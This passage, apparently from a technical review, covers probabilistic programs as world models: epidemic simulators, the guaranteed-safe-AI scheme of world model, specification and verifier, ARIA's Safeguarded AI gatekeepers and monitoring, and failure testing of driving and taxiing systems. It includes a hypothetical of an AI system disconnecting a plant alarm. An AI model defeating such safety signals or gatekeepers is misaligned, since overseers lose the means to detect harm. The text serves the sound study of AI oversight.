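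The nested version therefore avoids the optimism in the first example, but the policy still has to be independent of the epidemic's severity. In the example where the government reacts to severity, 560 of the 620 runs with the light policy succeed. A calculation that used those runs would put the light policy's success rate at 90 per cent instead of the true 70 per cent. The inner simulations have to impose the policy however severe the epidemic is.

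The test also treats all failures alike, whether hospitals are short of ten beds or ten thousand. Because it averages over the prior, it can accept a policy that is certain to fail in some circumstances. If the chance of a severe virus were 4 per cent, the light policy would succeed 96 per cent of the time and pass, despite failing in every severe epidemic. Whether that is acceptable depends on how far the 4 per cent estimate can be trusted.

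Nested sampling takes a lot of computation. Suppose the software simulates 20 epidemics for each policy and requires 19 successes. A policy that works only 90 per cent of the time would still pass this test 39 per cent of the time, so each policy needs many more simulations. With 1,000 epidemics per policy, the million runs in the influenza study would have covered only 1,000 policies, about as many as a grid with four values for each of the five controls. Wood and colleagues used the nested method only for the compartmental model. Both FRED studies condition directly on success, so their results can be misread in the ways described above.

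### Malaria and global epidemics

Before the pandemic, Gram-Hansen, Schröder de Witt and colleagues had connected pyprob to OpenMalaria and EMOD, two detailed agent-based disease simulators written in C++ that policymakers use (*Hijacking Malaria Simulators with Probabilistic Programming*, 2019). As with Sherpa, they redirected the simulators' random-number calls to pyprob. They also replaced the main function with one that lets pyprob start each run.

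A malaria simulator produces one trace for each member of the population, whereas Sherpa produces one per event. A standard three-year OpenMalaria scenario with 5,000 people generates about four terabytes of raw traces, which is too much to keep in memory. Gram-Hansen and colleagues therefore extended pyprob to analyse the traces while the simulation runs.

Gram-Hansen and colleagues tested the system on a scenario resembling the town of Ifakara in Tanzania, with 100 people, a constant climate and no migration. This produced a diagram for each simulator, showing which random choices follow which and with what probability. A modeller can compare the diagrams to find where each program handles the same process, such as the growth of the parasite inside a person. This could help to explain why two models of the same disease disagree. But Gram-Hansen and colleagues go too far in suggesting that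 the probabilities identify the processes that matter most for the outcome. A rare step may affect the number of infections more than one that occurs in every run.

The 2019 paper includes no inference from malaria data, and it lists conditioning on the simulators' output as a goal for future work. *Simulation Intelligence* (2021), a review of scientific simulation, describes a system for the same two simulators as providing "full Bayesian inference", which is more than the 2019 paper demonstrates.

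GLEaMviz, a hand-built model of global epidemics, shows that a simulator can be useful without inference. *The GLEaMviz computational tool* (Van den Broeck, Gioannini and colleagues, 2011) describes a program that divides the world into 3,362 populations in 220 countries and connects them with data on flights and commuting. Users draw their own compartments, enter the rates and starting conditions, and get a map of how the epidemic spreads. In one example simulation, treating 30 per cent of people with flu symptoms with antiviral drugs delayed the peak in North America and Western Europe by about six weeks.

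The paper describes no way to infer the inputs from data or from a goal. The parameters for the flu example came from separately fitting the same underlying model to data from the 2009 pandemic. Someone could run rejection sampling around the simulator, but Van den Broeck and colleagues report that simulating one year took a couple of minutes on a fast desktop computer of the time. At two minutes each, the million runs that Wood and colleagues used for a single county would have taken that computer nearly four years.

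## What a safety guarantee requires of a world model

A planner uses a model to find a good policy. In a safety guarantee, an AI system proposes the policy, and someone uses the model to check whether that policy could do harm. Flaws in the model matter more here than in planning, because a capable system can search through far more options.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general scheme for these checks. It is a position paper by 17 researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and contains no experiments.

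### World model, specification and verifier

The scheme has three parts besides the AI system itself.

| Part | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| World model | An action by the AI system and the current situation | The possible consequences and how probable they are |
| Safety specification | Those consequences | Whether they are acceptable |
| Verifier | The AI system or one of its outputs, the world model and the specification | A proof that the specification holds, or a limit on the probability that it fails |

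Suppose an AI system advises a government on when to lift epidemic restrictions. The world model could be an epidemic program like the ones above, and the specification might allow at most a 1 per cent chance that hospitals run out of beds within 60 days. When the system proposes a date, the verifier has to show that the date meets this limit. If it can't, the restrictions stay. The proof doesn't have to cover how the system chose the date, so the system can be an opaque neural network. The verifier could also try to verify the whole system before anyone uses it, but then the proof would have to cover every situation the system might meet.

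Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from Level 0, no specification, to Level 7, a complete account of what humans might want in every context. The limit on hospital beds is at Level 3, a hand-written rule about one limited property. They rank verifiers from Level 0 to Level 10 and consider Level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. Probabilistic inference that converges only in the limit, such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, is at Level 6.

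Some claims need no world model. An engineer could prove from the code alone that the system never recommends lifting restrictions while reported infections are rising, because the claim concerns only the system's inputs and outputs. A claim about how many hospital beds will be filled does need a world model, because that number also depends on the virus and on how people respond to the recommendation, and neither is in the code. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this as the difference between input-output and input-outcome relations. A specification may also refer to something nobody can observe, such as the true number of infections, and then the model has to infer it.

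The obvious alternative is to test the system in the real world and count the failures. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This evidence is weak, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still complete a million miles without a failure 37 per cent of the time. Ruling out that rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million miles without a failure. The conclusion also assumes that future conditions will resemble the test, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to autonomous cars. Relying on the test therefore means relying on an unwritten model of those drivers.

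### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the design of the AI system |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings are opaque |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to known human-made models |
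| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | A model with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world |

They then say that building a model by hand would put it "on Level 4 or 5", which doesn't fit their own definitions. A hand-built model can't be at Level 5, because Level 5 has no world model. To reach Level 4, it needs a proof that everything the physics allows has a counterpart in the model. For example, a model in which a car takes 30 to 50 metres to stop is a sound abstraction if the physics never allows a stopping distance outside that range, even if the range is wider than necessary.

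Few hand-built models come with such a proof. The examples Dalrymple and colleagues cite include GLEaMviz, whose travel patterns nobody could derive from physical laws, and Sherpa. Sherpa comes closer because it implements established physics, but its code would still need a formal proof.

By these definitions, a hand-written probabilistic program is at Level 3 if it describes causes and effects and experts have fully audited it. Without the audit, it doesn't fit any level on the scale. Even an audited program can be wrong, and experts who examined the Imperial College model of lockdowns still disagreed about what it measured.

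The higher levels also cover fewer questions. Level 5 suits claims such as "this program returns the list in alphabetical order", which can hold whatever the world is like. It can hardly ever support a claim that an action is harmless, because almost any action is harmful in some possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that at Level 4, even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't determine. Someone has to infer those facts from data, which is what probabilistic programs are for. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore expect real systems to mix levels, with stronger models for the engineering and weaker ones for people.

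### Readable assumptions

To support a safety guarantee, a world model needs readable assumptions, the ability to answer causal questions about actions, parts that can be combined, an accurate account of its uncertainty, and a known domain of validity. Probabilistic programs meet some of these requirements much better than others.

Probabilistic programs are readable, because an auditor can look up each assumption in the code. Dalrymple and colleagues expect hand-written models to give the best understanding of what a model assumes and where it applies.

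An auditor can read an assumption without seeing what it implies. The Imperial model's prior on the effects of interventions takes one line, but it took a separate calculation to show how strongly that prior favoured a single dominant intervention. Simulating from the prior before fitting any data can reveal such implications, so an audit should include running the program as well as reading it. A short program is also less readable when it calls a huge simulator or a neural network.

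The model also has to be detailed enough to include whatever the specification mentions. CDC's regression can estimate whether infections are growing, but checking a limit on hospital beds requires a model that includes beds. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract model can make verification easier, with some loss of accuracy.

### Observing a variable and intervening on it

A verifier needs to predict what will happen if the AI system takes an action. This differs from predicting what usually happens when people observe that action, and a model can do one well and the other badly.

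Suppose a plant overheats in 1 per cent of hours. Its alarm sounds in 99 per cent of the hours when it overheats and in 2 per cent of the others.

```
hot   = sample(Bernoulli(0.01))                    # is the plant overheating?
alarm = sample(Bernoulli(0.99 if hot else 0.02))   # does the alarm sound?
```

An operator who notices that the alarm is silent has good evidence that the plant is fine. By Bayes' rule, the probability of overheating is

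p(hot | silent) = (0.01 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 0.0001.

Now suppose that an AI system disconnects the alarm. Its silence then carries no information about the plant, so the probability of overheating is still 0.01. In Judea Pearl's notation for causal models, this probability is p(hot | do(silent)). A verifier that confused it with p(hot | silent) would report that disconnecting the alarm made overheating about a hundred times less likely.

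In a program, intervening means replacing the second line with `alarm = False` and leaving the rest unchanged. Observing means keeping the line and conditioning on its result. With weighted runs, both operations set the alarm to silent and differ only in the weights. Intervention leaves the weights unchanged, while observation multiplies each run's weight by the probability of silence, which is 0.01 if the plant is hot and 0.98 if it isn't.

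This works only if the program follows the direction of cause and effect, which no language can check. Here is a second program for the same plant:

```
alarm = sample(Bernoulli(0.0297))
hot   = sample(Bernoulli(1/3 if alarm else 0.0001))
```

Apart from rounding, both programs give the same probability to every combination of heat and alarm, so they would fit any record of the plant equally well and give the same posterior for any observation. But setting the alarm to silent in the second program lowers the probability of overheating to 0.0001, because in that program the alarm causes the overheating. Only knowledge of how the plant works, or an experiment in which someone disconnects the alarm, can show which program is right. Probabilistic programs can answer causal questions, but the people who write them have to supply the causal knowledge.

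Some specifications also compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme she directs, gives the example of limiting the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". The simplest way to make this comparison is to run the model twice, once with the action and once without, and compare the probabilities of harm.

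Comparing the rates of harm with and without an action doesn't show which patients the action affects. Suppose 3 per cent of patients come to harm with the action and 3 per cent without it. The action may have no effect on anyone, or it may save 3 per cent of patients and injure a different 3 per cent. To distinguish these cases, the software has to rerun each trace with the same random choices and change only the action. If the program draws a number u between 0 and 1 for each patient and reports harm whenever u is below 0.03, the action changes nothing. If the program reports harm when u is below 0.03 without the action and above 0.97 with it, the action injures 3 per cent of patients who would have been fine. Even a randomised trial couldn't distinguish these two programs, because each patient either gets the action or doesn't. A specification that depends on such counterfactuals therefore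 relies on assumptions that may never be testable with data.

### Combining parts

Programs combine easily because one function's output can be another's input. A team could write a hospital model and connect it to an existing epidemic model without changing either. Combining parts is difficult when they share causes.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a common calculation in safety engineering. If two redundant components each fail with probability at most 1/n, and the failures are independent, both fail with probability at most 1/n². Two sensors that each fail once in 1,000 hours would then fail together once in a million hours. But if half of each sensor's failures come from fog, which blinds both, the sensors fail together about once in 2,000 hours, 500 times as often, even though each is as reliable as before.

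A probabilistic program can represent this by sampling the fog once and using that value in both sensor models. If different teams wrote the models separately, someone has to notice that both need the fog, and the program will still run without an error if nobody does. Inference also becomes harder as parts are added, as it did for likelihood weighting with ten polls.

### Uncertainty and the limits of the model

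Probabilistic programs express uncertainty very well when people can put it into numbers, but they do worse with Knightian uncertainty, where nobody has good grounds for any particular probability. Every `sample` statement needs a distribution, so a modeller who knows nothing about a quantity still has to make a claim about how likely its values are. Even the uniform prior in the poll was such a claim.

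Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both kinds of uncertainty, especially for human behaviour, where they doubt that anyone can write a model both accurate and readable. They suggest nondeterminism, which leaves a choice open and requires the safety claim to hold for every option. The main probabilistic languages have no statement for such a choice, so researchers have to add one.

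The languages also don't supply a domain of validity. Stan lets users declare that a noise level must be positive, but not that an epidemic model applies only until a new variant appears. After one does, the program will keep producing forecasts, with intervals that look as precise as before.

A program can calculate how surprising new data are. In the worked run of the small epidemic program, the probability of 60 or more reported deaths on day 9 is about 0.0014, so such a report would strongly suggest that something had changed. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring while an AI system is in use, with a simpler backup system ready to take over, because nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period and moving it to a safe mode if it fails its next verification.

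Monitoring can detect a problem too late, however. Because COVID-19 deaths lagged infections, a monitor that tracked only deaths would have detected a change in transmission weeks after it happened. The detection delay has to be short compared with the time in which harm can occur, and a safety case should state both times.

### Other modelling languages

Engineers had ways of describing changing systems long before probabilistic programming. Ammann lists several, including differential equations, Markov processes, Petri nets and hybrid automata. Their differences are easiest to see when each is used to describe the same epidemic, in a town of 1,000 people who are each susceptible, infectious or recovered.

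| Formalism | The epidemic | What it makes easy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential equations | Each group's size changes smoothly at a given rate | Fast calculation, well-understood mathematics | No chance events in the basic form |
| Markov decision process | The state is the number of people in each group, and each day the government picks an action with known transition probabilities | Finding the worst or best result over all policies | Too many states |
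| Petri net | An infection removes one susceptible and one infectious token and adds two infectious ones | Showing what can happen at the same time and what stays constant | No probabilities or data in the basic form |
| Hybrid automaton | The epidemic follows one set of equations when schools are open and another when they are closed, with a rule for switching | Software that controls a physical process | Hard to analyse, even without chance |
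| Probabilistic program | Code draws the unknown rates and simulates the infections | Learning unknown quantities from data | General methods usually give estimates, not proofs |

Differential equations can mislead when numbers are small. If one infectious person arrives in the town and the reproduction number is 2, the equations always predict an outbreak. In a simple random model, where the length of each infection follows an exponential distribution, the chain of infections dies out by chance half the time.

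A Markov decision process consists of a list of states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state under every action. It therefore describes interventions directly. If there are few enough states, software can compute the highest probability of disaster over all possible policies, which is what many specifications require. The town of 1,000 people has 501,501 possible states, which is manageable. With the six compartments that Wood and colleagues used for COVID-19, it would have more than eight trillion.

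In a Petri net, tokens move between places according to fixed rules. An infection turns one susceptible token into an infectious one, and a recovery turns an infectious token into a recovered one, so an engineer can see from the rules alone that the total stays at 1,000. This makes the nets popular for modelling factories and communication protocols, where many things happen at once. Stochastic Petri nets add random timing, and many of them compactly describe a Markov process.

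Hybrid automata suit devices such as insulin pumps, in which software switches between modes while a physical quantity changes continuously. No algorithm can decide, for every hybrid automaton, whether it will ever reach a dangerous state. Analysis tools therefore restrict the equations or compute a set that includes every state the device can reach and some it can't. If that set contains no dangerous state, the device is safe in the model.

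A probabilistic program can simulate all of these, using small time steps for the equations if necessary. The drawback of this flexibility is that software that receives an arbitrary program can't assume a finite list of states or a fixed set of rules. For a safety case, it makes sense to use the most restrictive formalism that fits each part of the system and to keep probabilistic programs for the parts with unknown quantities and data. An analyst could, for example, use a probabilistic program to infer the transition probabilities of a Markov decision process, then verify the process with other software. The verification would have to cover the whole range of plausible probabilities, because a proof based only on the best estimates would ignore their uncertainty.

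### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt described here to build tools for this scheme is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple launched it, and Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, later took over as director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show AI systems doing useful work, possibly in energy networks or clinical trials, behind a "gatekeeper" that checked their outputs against a world model. ARIA hoped these demonstrations would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

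In November 2025, the programme dropped its machine-learning strand, for which it had set aside £18 million. Dalrymple explained why in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). AI systems had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. ARIA would instead expand its toolkit for mathematical modelling and proof, and extend it to software, hardware and systems of several AI agents. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of the power grid and other infrastructure.

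ARIA then cancelled the next funding round for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment, and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make dangerous dual-use systems openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

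Ammann's May 2026 thesis aims for a common substrate in which people can write, combine and refine many modelling languages. She argues that choosing any single language would limit the programme too early. The substrate would cover discrete and continuous systems with deterministic, random or nondeterministic dynamics, and represent both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. She expects its foundations to come from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. She compares the ambition to the relational model that Edgar Codd published in 1970, which became the basis for SQL databases. Probabilistic programs would then be one of several ways to write world models, and the substrate would supply some of what they lack.

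The choice of cybersecurity makes early success more likely. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier programme by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. A world model of software can also be much simpler than one of an epidemic, because software's behaviour follows from its code and the hardware, and the rest of the model mainly describes what an attacker can do. Success in cybersecurity would therefore be weak evidence that anyone can write an adequate model of patients or drivers.

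Ammann names epidemiology, climate, ecology and macroeconomics as a later frontier, and says that these fields may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". Consistency is a much weaker target. A consistency check on the lockdown model could confirm that its infections, deaths and population totals agreed with one another, but it could not have settled the dispute about what reduced transmission.

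ARIA has also funded theoretical work on probabilistic programs. It lists 22 theory projects, seven of which it had marked as closed by August 2026. Staton leads an active project on categorical probability, which uses category theory to describe how random processes combine. Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard at the University of Kent lead another on "higher-order" probabilistic programs, in which functions can be passed around like any other value. To analyse these programs' quantitative properties, they are developing type systems, which are rules that software checks before a program runs. Other projects cover Petri nets, stochastic modelling and methods of proof. ARIA wants the theory teams to produce a single definition of the languages, about as long as a dissertation. The funding is not yet evidence that the languages will work on a large model.

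The applied project closest to a hand-built world model concerns pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA says its existing cyber-physical projects will run to their scheduled end.

ARIA's newest awards fund eight projects, all in cybersecurity, with aims that range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has since opened a rolling call for more teams, who must build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs and state the threats and assumptions the proofs cover. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and ARIA will have a separate group attack each verified system.

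## Uses in driving, aviation, robotics and nuclear-test monitoring

Engineers were already using probabilistic programs to test cars and aircraft, and to help robots interpret camera images, before ARIA moved its main focus from physical systems to cybersecurity. The organisation that monitors the nuclear test-ban treaty uses a probabilistic model to find earthquakes and explosions. Of these projects, only the vehicle tests have both a model of an AI system's surroundings and a precise safety specification. They search for failures but can't prove that there are none, so they lack a verifier.

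### Describing a scene in Scenic

Anyone who tests a driving system in a simulator has to decide which scenes to simulate. Placing a dozen cars completely at random produces mostly nonsense, with cars facing sideways or overlapping. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018), in *Scenic*, introduced a probabilistic programming language for describing more useful scenes. This program puts a badly parked car in view of the car under test:

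```
import gtaLib
ego = Car
spot = OrientedPoint on visible curb
badAngle = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * (10, 20) deg
Car left of spot by 0.5,
    facing badAngle relative to roadDirection
```

The first line loads the roads and car models of the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which renders the images. The second creates the car that carries the camera. The program gives no position for this car, so Scenic places it by default at a uniformly random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic there. The third line picks a random point on the curb visible to the camera. The fourth picks a random angle between 10 and 20 degrees, to the left or right with equal probability. The last statement creates a second car, leaves half a metre between its edge and the curb, and turns it by that angle. Placing this car requires its width, which depends on a randomly chosen model, and Scenic works out the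 order of these steps itself.

Scenic automatically rejects scenes in which objects overlap, extend beyond the permitted area or are invisible to the camera. Users can add their own requirements. For example, `require car2 can see ego` conditions the program on the second car facing roughly towards the camera.

A soft requirement, written `require[0.5]`, enforces a condition in half of the scenes and leaves it to chance in the rest. If the condition holds by chance in 10 per cent of scenes, the soft requirement raises that to 55 per cent. To get this result, the software must decide only once per scene whether to enforce the condition. If it decided again after every rejected attempt, the condition would hold in only 18 per cent of scenes.

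Scenic uses rejection sampling, but reduces the number of attempts by first ruling out impossible positions, such as points so near the edge of the road that a car centred there would stick out. The language forbids `if` statements that depend on random values to make this analysis possible. Fremont and colleagues report that all the reasonable scenarios they tried needed at most several hundred attempts per scene, which took a few seconds.

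Most probabilistic programs condition on measurements, but a Scenic program usually contains none. Its requirements limit the scenes to those the programmer wants, so it produces test cases and training data rather than conclusions about real traffic.

Fremont and colleagues studied a neural network that detects cars in images but did poorly when one car partly hid another. They replaced 250 of its 5,000 training images with images of overlapping cars generated with Scenic. Precision, the share of detections that are correct, rose from 62.8 to 68.9 per cent on such images and stayed at about 73 per cent on ordinary ones. These figures are averages over eight training runs, whose results varied by several points.

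In another experiment, a network mistook one car for three. The researchers wrote variations of the scene that changed a few features at a time, and found that cars being close to the camera contributed to the error. Replacing a tenth of the training images with close-up cars raised precision on a general test set from 82.9 to 87.4 per cent, but lowered the share of cars that the network found from 92.7 to 91.6 per cent. Training on cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the original image, a standard way to make more training data, lowered precision to 78.7 per cent.

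These scenes were all static, but *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes a version of Scenic with moving agents. In its example, a badly parked car pulls out into the lane of the car under test, which follows the lane until something comes within a safety distance and then switches to collision avoidance. *Scenic* (2020), a later paper with the same short title as the original, adds ways to combine several scenarios into a more complex one. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, includes a tool that generates Scenic programs from a structured list of the map, each vehicle's manoeuvre and the vehicles' relative positions.

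### Searching for failures with VerifAI

VerifAI, a toolkit that Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) present in *VERIFAI*, looks for scenes in which a system fails. It repeats four steps:

1. Choose a scene, for example by sampling from a Scenic program.
2. Run the system in a simulator, starting from that scene.
3. Score the run against a specification.
4. Record the result and, if the search method uses feedback, choose the next scene accordingly.

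The specification is a formula about the whole run, such as "the aircraft is always within 1.5 metres of the centre line". VerifAI calculates the margin by which the run met or broke the rule, because a pass or fail alone would give the search little guidance. For this rule, the score is 1.5 metres minus the largest deviation, so a run that strays 1.4 metres passes with a score of 0.1, and one that strays 4 metres fails with −2.5. An optimiser can look for lower scores even before it has found a failure.

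Computer scientists call this search falsification. One failing run disproves the claim that the system always meets its specification in the simulator, but no number of passing runs can prove it if the scenes vary continuously. If the tester samples scenes at random, passing runs can support a weaker claim about how often the system fails.

### Steering an aircraft along a runway

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes the use of Scenic and VerifAI to test TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A hand-written controller then steers using these estimates. Boeing did not initially tell the university researchers which images it had used for training, so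 they had no hints about where the network might be weak.

The Scenic program used to test TaxiNet varied the time of day, clouds, rain, and the aircraft's starting position and angle. Each test ran for 30 seconds in the flight simulator X-Plane. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centre line, so the specification allowed it 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres and then required it to stay there. TaxiNet met this specification in only 55.2 per cent of more than 4,000 random runs, and it left the runway in 9.1 per cent.

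VerifAI's record of the runs helped explain why. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning, and it veered off course about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. It also performed erratically on clear afternoons. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon, so they repeated the tests with shadows turned off, and the erratic performance disappeared. They also repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimate. The aircraft met the specification every time, which showed that the controller was not at fault.

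They retrained the network on images from Scenic scenes, keeping the training set the same size.

| Version of the network | Met the specification | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra scenes near the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version did better at the crossing but worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. Concentrating on known failures could also make a network worse. When the researchers continued training the network trained on random scenes with 20 per cent more images, all from the crossing, its success rate fell from 82 to 73 per cent. Adding the same number of random scenes instead raised it to 85 per cent.

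VerifAI could also find the crossing without human help. It used cross-entropy sampling, which repeatedly shifts the distribution of scenes towards those that fail. After about 1,200 runs with the network retrained on random scenes, it chose a starting point between 1,400 and 1,600 metres 79 per cent of the time. This method finds failures efficiently, but the share of runs that fail is not the system's failure rate, because the search favours scenes that cause failures.

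The rates in the table apply only to the chosen distribution of scenes. An aircraft in normal use would rarely start 8 metres off the centre line at an angle of 30 degrees. The same program and simulator produced both the training images and the tests for the retrained networks, so the improvement may be smaller on a real runway. Fremont and colleagues write that a 14 per cent failure rate is "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system", and that TaxiNet was a prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

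### Simulated failures on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) examines whether failures seen in simulation also happen with a real car. The researchers used a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving system, and built a detailed simulation of a test site in Concord, California.

In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then continues. The Scenic program varied three quantities uniformly: the pedestrian waited 7 to 15 seconds before setting off, walked 4 to 7 metres, and hesitated for 1 to 3 seconds. The specification required more than 2.5 metres between the centre of the car and the centre of the pedestrian at all times. (The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre.)

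About 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated tests broke this rule. The researchers chose seven tests to repeat on the track with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. Two had failed in simulation, three had passed but were close to failing cases, and two had passed comfortably.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Passed, close to failing cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
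| Passed comfortably | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Simulated failures therefore recurred on the track in 62.5 per cent of runs, including one in which the car hit the dummy, while 93.3 per cent of the runs predicted to be safe were safe. If the simulation had no bearing on the track results, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. But the sample is small, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the recurrence rate is wide, from about 24 to 91 per cent. Even that interval assumes the eight runs were independent, although they repeated only two cases.

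Track testing is slow, so choosing the right cases matters. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs. Because only one simulated test in 50 broke the rule, choosing cases at random would have been a poor use of that time.

The recordings also showed what had probably gone wrong. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, and in the other four unsafe runs it kept switching between yielding and going first.

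In the one unexpected failure, the closest approach was 1.94 metres, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. To measure such differences, the researchers re-simulated four track runs five times each, using the timings recorded on the track. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't fully model a slight uphill slope. Identical simulations also differed from one another, because of either Apollo or its connection to the simulator. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulation was "not yet accurate enough" to provide guarantees about the real car by itself, though it was accurate enough to help them decide what to test.

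### Written scenarios and learned driving simulators

Scenic samples a scene, and the simulator determines how it looks and how the car moves through it. Developers can also train a neural network on recordings of real traffic to serve as the simulator. Such a simulator can reproduce details that nobody thought to specify, such as how drivers edge forward at a busy junction, and may give the system under test more realistic input.

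A tester can't read the assumptions of a learned world model or be sure that it ever produces a rare combination of events. The original Scenic paper, from 2018, describes similar problems with generative adversarial networks, an early kind of image generator, which it says need training data to start with and don't easily accept explicit constraints. Developers can now steer some generators with written instructions, but a request for "a hesitant pedestrian" doesn't define a distribution the way the interval `(1, 3)` does in a Scenic program.

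A Scenic program could choose the situation, and a learned simulator could fill in the appearance and the other drivers' behaviour. An auditor could then check which situations the test covered, but someone would still have to compare the learned simulator's results with track tests.

### Finding seismic events

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would ban all nuclear explosions. The organisation preparing for it, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide sensor network that includes about 120 seismic stations. Software first converts each station's signal into a list of arrivals, the times at which a wave seems to have reached the station. The harder step is to work out which arrivals at different stations came from the same event. The network records many thousands of arrivals a day, and up to 90 per cent are false. *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) reports that the automatic system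 in use at the time missed nearly a third of the relevant events, and that about half of the events it reported were spurious. A large team of analysts corrected its output.

NET-VISA, their alternative, infers the events from a generative model with three main parts:

- Events happen at random, on average 4.6 times an hour, each with a location, depth, time and magnitude. Events of a given magnitude or more are ten times as common as those at least one unit larger.
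- Each event can send 14 kinds of seismic wave to each station. The chance that a station detects one depends on the event's magnitude, depth and distance. The model also predicts the time, direction and strength of the arrival, with some error.
- Stations also record false arrivals caused by noise, and extra arrivals in the tail of an earlier signal.

Because the number of events is not known in advance, Arora's *Model-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* calls the model an open-universe probability model, the kind that the language BLOG was designed to express. NET-VISA has its own inference algorithm, which proposes events, reassigns arrivals, adjusts each event's location and deletes events that explain too little. It returns the most probable set of events it can find, not a full posterior.

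Unlike older methods, NET-VISA also takes account of stations that detected nothing. Suppose each of ten stations would record a matching arrival with probability 0.8 if a certain event had happened and 0.05 if it had not, and only three record one. Each of these three multiplies the odds of the event by 16, so together they favour it by about 4,100 to 1. But each of the seven silent stations multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, so the ten stations together count against the event by about 13 to 1. If the event were weaker, so that each station had only a 0.3 chance of recording it, the same data would favour it by about 25 to 1. The silent stations can therefore change the most probable explanation from a large event to a small one.

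The prior on location matters particularly for the treaty, because a nuclear test could take place where earthquakes never happen. To allow for this, the prior spreads 0.1 per cent of events evenly over the Earth and draws the other 99.9 per cent from a map based on past seismic activity. At 4.6 events an hour worldwide, that 0.1 per cent is about one event every nine days. An explosion in a quiet region therefore needs stronger evidence than an earthquake on a known fault, and how much stronger is partly a policy decision.

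Arora and colleagues tested NET-VISA on seven days of data that they had not used to fit the model, and treated the analysts' final list as the truth. NET-VISA missed about 60 per cent fewer events than the existing system without reporting more false ones. If the existing system missed a third of events, NET-VISA would miss about 13 per cent. NET-VISA also found some events that the analysts had missed but that appeared in a more comprehensive US catalogue, so the comparison may understate its accuracy.

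The CTBTO began running NET-VISA alongside the older software in July 2017, and its analysts started using the results in January 2018. As of January 2020, NET-VISA supplemented the older system's list of events but had not replaced it. NET-VISA detects events, and people still check its results. A lower overall rate of missed earthquakes does not establish an upper limit on the chance of missing a deliberately concealed nuclear test.

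### Locating objects on a table

*3DP3* (Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2021) infers where objects are from a depth image, which records the distance to each visible point. Its model, written in Gen, arranges objects in a scene and calculates the depth image that a camera would record, allowing for noise and stray points. Conditioning the model on a real image gives a posterior over the arrangement.

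The model also represents which objects rest flat on others. A clamp lying on a box has to line up with the top of the box, so the part of the image showing the box also helps to locate the clamp. With five objects there are 1,296 possible structures of this kind. The software starts from an estimate by DenseFusion, a neural network, and improves it with Markov chain Monte Carlo. Some moves shift an object, while others leave every object in place and change only the model's record of what an object rests on.

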